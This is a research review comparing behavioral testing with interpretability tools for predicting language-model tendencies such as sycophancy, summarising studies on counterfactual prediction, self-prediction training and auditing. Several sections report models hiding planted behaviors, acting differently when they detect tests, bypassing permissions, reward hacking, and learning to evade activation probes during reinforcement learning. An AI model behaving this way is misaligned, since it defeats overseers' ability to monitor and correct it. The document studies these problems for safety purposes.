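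Their objection to pure pragmatism is that success on a test matters only if it carries over to the intended use, which depends on why the method worked. A company that offers a model as an arithmetic tutor could ablate the mechanism in the coverage example and remove all of the sycophancy its students would meet, without needing to know whether the mechanism also affects opinions or whether a backup exists there. If the company later let the tutor comment on students' essays, the model would still flatter them 30% of the time, and the arithmetic tests would not have revealed this.

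## Does looking inside predict a model's tendencies better than watching its behavior?

The company with the arithmetic tutor could have discovered the flattery without interpretability, by asking the model to comment on a few essays. Running more prompts is often the easiest way to learn what a model tends to do. An explanation of the model's internals improves on that only if it helps predict something that more prompts would miss or reveal too late.

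### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether internal tools help in this way. They judge an explanation by counterfactual simulatability, meaning whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. To collect test cases, they built a pipeline called CHIVE, which has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, 30 times each.
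2. **Screen.** An investigator model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of the answers to a prompt. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognizing that behavior.
3. **Investigate.** The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and collects 30 new answers each time. Another model applies the yes-or-no question to every answer, which gives the behavior's rate after each edit.
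4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The call randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave a wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the parameters to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers. With the names "upper" and "lower", it appeared about 57% of the time, and removing the rest of the program made little difference. Gemma evidently relied on the meanings of the parameter names.

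Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth, because many of the investigator's explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a certain edit would change the behavior's rate by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and drop the cases in between. With 30 answers before the edit and 30 after, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points, so dropping these cases removes most of the claims that chance would have mislabeled.

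An AI agent then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs, it could also use a tool up to five times to read the model's activations. The tool was an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary words; or an SAE, which lists the most active features with a description of each. All three had helped in earlier tests where agents looked for behaviors that researchers had planted by fine-tuning.

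The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The scores measure how well each agent told true claims from false ones, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Agent | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

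None of the tools helped any of the agents, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions worse. The tools also didn't help with Qwen3-8B or when Opus could make more calls.

Karvonen and colleagues report that the tools' outputs usually included both the feature that the edit would change and the behavior, but rarely a statement that one caused the other. The natural-language autoencoder produced an explicit causal statement for only three of the 479 true claims they examined. Looser hints of causation were more common for true claims (47%) than for false ones (30%), but they mostly repeated information already in the conversation. In terms of the causal ladder, the tools provided only associational evidence for claims about interventions.

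Some outputs were misleading. In one conversation, a user asked about streamers' goals without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, a group that includes xQc, so Opus wrongly predicted that changing the default would have no effect. Across all the claims, the autoencoder mostly pushed Opus toward predicting no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

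The result is limited because most of the behaviors were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. Anyone able to sample the model could also have run the edit instead of predicting its effect. People most need internal tools when they can't run such a check. The agents were not allowed to steer the model or patch its activations, since that would have come close to running the experiment. Methods that trace circuits or examine weights might do better than these three.

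The study also doesn't test whether a trait direction can predict a disposition such as average sycophancy over many prompts, because each claim concerns the rate of a behavior on one prompt. Errors on single prompts could partly cancel in an average, as they do in studies of people. Changing the pipeline's screening step to look for sycophancy instead of unexpected behavior in general would allow a more direct test.

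Anthropic uses similar tools in its reports on new models, for example to support a statement that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed its permissions had it viewed doing so as illegitimate, which is a causal claim. They recommend treating such claims as suggestive until an experiment confirms them.

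### Training a model to predict itself

The same experiments can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer yes or no when shown one of their own conversations and a claim about an edit. They used about 37,000 claims for Qwen3-8B and about 40,000 for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. On new investigations, including some based on simulated safety audits unlike the training data, both models did much better than before training and about as well as Claude Opus 4.8.

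One of the other tests measured sycophancy, which the training had not targeted. Each prompt contained a forum post about a personal conflict, followed by the user's opinion on whether the poster had behaved badly. The model had agreed with the user and now had to say whether its verdict would change if the opinion were removed. For each model, the correct answer was yes in 150 cases and no in 150.

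| Who predicted | Said yes when the opinion mattered | Said yes when it did not | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 82% | 9% | 87% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 11% | 0% | 56% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 65% |

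The smaller model learned to identify most of the verdicts that depended on the user's opinion. The larger model still almost always answered that the opinion had no effect, but its answer probabilities were better than its answers at distinguishing verdicts that depended on the opinion from those that didn't.

A model might predict its own behavior well because it has access to its internal state. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about themselves and about each other. Neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had found that the same two models did have an advantage in predicting themselves, but on the narrower question of whether removing a hint would change an answer. This advantage may be fragile, or it may take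 more data to appear across a wider range of behavior. In the CHIVE experiments, the improvement in prediction seems to come from records of the model's behavior, which another model can learn from equally well.

Asking for a reason instead of a prediction gave worse results. When Opus was asked to explain the verdicts on the forum posts, it attributed every one to the user's opinion, even though half of them would have been the same without it. Someone who reads a conversation and sees agreement can easily make the same mistake.

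### The case for starting with behavior

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers should study behavior first to answer questions about trust, steering and prediction. They mainly criticize research that looks inside language models for beliefs, desires and intentions. Researchers who do this list the features a belief should have, such as being accurate and guiding action, and then search for an internal state that has them.

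Friedman and Duede object that different mental states can fit the same internal evidence. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, they take accepting a claim to mean treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer, for example, may accept a client's innocence during a trial. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can distinguish belief from acceptance, but an experimenter can do so by changing the evidence or the stakes. If a model endorses a user's wrong sum in conversation but uses the right one when it prepares the user's invoice, that would suggest it had only accepted the wrong sum.

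They call their alternative "ecologically sensitive behavioral analysis". A language model's environment is the conversation, and researchers can vary at least four things: the model's weights and standing instructions, the prompt, the available tools, and the earlier conversation. For example, they cite Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their views on issues such as banning single-use plastics and observed related choices, such as which utensils to use. Without examining any activations, Geng and colleagues found that both the stated views and the choices shifted after the models had debated an issue or read about it.

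The argument has a precedent in neuroscience. Krakauer and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. They also describe research on fish that sense their surroundings with electric fields. Researchers had mapped how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. They had to watch the fish hunt to realize that prey produce much narrower signals. When they tested the fish with those narrower signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

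Friedman and Duede also call for severe tests, meaning tests that a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. Asking a model 20 polite arithmetic questions is not a severe test of the claim that it isn't sycophantic, because many sycophantic models would also answer them correctly.

They don't reject mechanistic work, and they accept that behavior in one context may not carry over to another. They regard the slower progress this implies as appropriate caution. Their objection to internal evidence is weaker for sycophancy than for belief, because researchers can compare an internal measure of a disposition directly with behavior. But a disposition also covers untested situations, where behavioral evidence is least informative.

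### What tests of behavior can miss

Barez and colleagues define behavioral methods as those that examine a model's outputs on a finite set of inputs. They argue that safety-critical uses also require understanding the mechanism behind those outputs. One reason is that a finite test can miss rare behavior. If a model gives a dangerous kind of sycophantic answer once in 1,000 responses, a test of 100 responses will miss it about 90% of the time.

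*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses steering to reduce this problem. The researchers sample from a model steered to show the behavior more often, then weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered model. Suppose the original model gives a particular sycophantic answer 0.1% of the time and the steered model gives it 20% of the time. In 500 samples, the answer would appear about 100 times rather than once or not at all, and each appearance would count as 0.1/20, or 0.005. The estimated rate would then be 100 × 0.005 / 500, or 0.1%, which matches the original model's rate. For sycophancy and hallucination, this method was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size tested.

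The steering vector doesn't have to be the model's own mechanism for sycophancy, because the weights correct for the steering. The method is therefore a better way to measure behavior, made possible by access to activations. It estimates the rate on a given prompt, so someone still has to find the prompts that matter.

Internal tools have done less well at finding tendencies that a model conceals. *AuditBench* (2026) contains models trained not to confess their planted behaviors. The best tools for identifying those behaviors used only prompts and answers. Tools with access to the internals raised an agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in one group of models but made almost no difference in another. Some planted behaviors, including flattery, still showed up in ordinary answers.

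Auditing a model using only prompts and answers works less well when the model doesn't mention its bias. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), which planted biases in models that answer clinical questions, the success of audits without internal tools correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. Internal tools would be most valuable for models that don't mention their biases, but these two studies do not show that current tools can find the biases in those models.

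A model that recognizes tests is even harder to predict from its behavior. Suppose it agrees with 5% of false claims when a prompt looks like a test, and with 40% otherwise. A thousand more prompts that look like tests would only measure the 5% more precisely. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that models may behave strategically when they detect that they are being observed, and leave open how to design tests that allow for this. Internal signs of test awareness might help, but researchers can't reliably confirm them when the model's text doesn't mention being tested.

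The clearest evidence that internals can predict untested behavior comes from very small models. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 of them to classify strings of parentheses. The training data fitted two rules, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and the other proper nesting. It contained no strings like ")(", which satisfy the first rule but not the second. Every model was at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, so the models' answers there could not show which rule they had learned. But models with attention heads that tracked nesting violations in familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to strings of the new kind.

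When the researchers disabled these heads, they found that some had worked against the nesting rule. The attention pattern was a useful sign of the rule even where it did not help carry it out. A mechanism that passes causal tests may still be a more reliable predictor, since *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) found that features with a causal role predicted correct answers better than other features did, especially on unfamiliar kinds of input. Neither study involved sycophancy, and in the parentheses study the researchers knew both candidate rules in advance. Even *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), which argues for using interpretability to evaluate models, calls detecting failures of generalization a significant challenge for current methods.

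### Warning signs during training

Internal signals may also change before behavior does. The toxic persona feature that Wang and colleagues found was already more active in models that did not yet give misaligned answers. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that in models that had learned to exploit flaws in their reward, internal signs of this often appeared early in the written reasoning, well before the final answer.

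Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used trait directions to monitor models for misalignment during fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning a model, they extracted directions for seven traits, including sycophancy, honesty and power-seeking. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction. They used fine-tuning runs on four datasets to learn how these seven measurements relate to the rate of misaligned answers, then tested the monitor on three other datasets.

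The monitor missed 1.8% of the versions that gave misaligned answers more than 6% of the time, and falsely flagged 2.0% of the others. In 20 of 24 runs that became misaligned, it flagged the problem no later than the behavioral test did. That count includes ties, so it is better evidence of timely detection than of advance warning.

The seven numbers together were more informative than the total amount of movement. Two versions of Llama had moved equally far along the main axis of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. Harmless training can also cause large movements, and the monitor may need to be recalibrated for a different training method or starting model. The monitor targeted general misalignment, so its accuracy is only weak evidence of how well the sycophancy direction alone would track sycophancy.

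A single trait direction can measure a trait poorly even when the model hasn't been trained to evade it. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), the sycophancy direction scored only 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, at separating advice that mainly pushed back on the user from advice with no pushback. On the same scale, a direction for impoliteness scored 0.98 at separating contemptuous responses from others.

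### When training rewards a low reading

Developers may also want to use an internal measure of sycophancy to reduce it, by penalizing high-scoring responses during training. The score can then fall because the model becomes less sycophantic, or because its activations change so that the score no longer tracks sycophancy. The second can happen because a direction in the model's activations that detects a trait well may have little effect on that trait.

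In one small student experiment, penalizing a judge's sycophancy score lowered that score but raised the reading on a persona vector. Penalizing both lowered the reading without clearly changing the judge's score. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, with ten training runs per condition. They trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on three tasks with flawed rewards. In one task, patients suggested a diagnosis that was wrong half the time, and the model received partial credit for agreeing with a wrong suggestion. The model became more sycophantic, even though correct answers received more credit.

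Most of their analysis concerns a coding task. When they penalized answers that a probe flagged, the model still learned to exploit the task's flaw in most runs. At first, it did so in ways the probe already missed. Later, its internal representations also shifted, so the probe scored the same text lower than it had before training. Penalties from a judge that read only the text also failed in most runs, so the problem is not limited to monitoring activations.

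A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would hold up. Simulated monitors that were right only 70% of the time but made their errors at random did at least as well as the real ones. A trait direction's errors are systematic, so a model can exploit them in a way it can't exploit random errors.

Discarding flagged answers instead of penalizing them prevented the shift in representations, though the model could still exploit the probe's original blind spots. On the medical task, a simple probe penalty did not reduce sycophancy. When Wong and colleagues discarded flagged answers, made the probe more sensitive and used easier questions, sycophancy was 22.4 points lower than after training without a monitor, and about the same as in a model trained without the flawed reward. Correct answers also fell by 1.2 points.

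These probes were small classifiers, which are more flexible than a single trait direction, and the experiments used only one small model. Still, once an internal measurement affects the reward, a low value is weak evidence that the trait has declined. A developer needs a separate measure that wasn't used in training, such as human ratings of new conversations. Running the same text through the model before and after training would also show whether the measurement has shifted for identical text.

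### Which evidence to rely on

Watching a model's behavior predicts its tendencies better than looking inside when researchers can create the situations they care about, the trait is common enough to appear in a sample, and nothing about the test would make the model act differently than in ordinary use. Most everyday sycophancy meets these conditions. Researchers can usually find out whether a user's opinion changed a model's verdict by removing the opinion from the prompt and sampling again.

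Internal evidence can add more when the available answers fit several tendencies, as in the parentheses models, or when testing behavior at every stage of training would be impractical. Researchers then need to calibrate it against the behavior of similar models and keep it out of the reward. Alarms are also less reliable when the problem is rare. If 1% of model versions were misaligned, a monitor with Nghiem and colleagues' error rates would flag about 98 of the 100 misaligned versions in every 10,000, along with 198 of the 9,900 others. Only about a third of its alarms would be correct, so it would still make sense to run behavioral tests after an alarm.

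When a model may recognize tests, neither ordinary sampling nor reading its activations is enough to predict its tendencies. Researchers could suppress the activation direction they suspect represents test awareness and check whether the model becomes more sycophantic on the same prompts. If it did, and suppressing random directions of the same size had no such effect, that would be evidence that the suspected direction had been reducing sycophancy.
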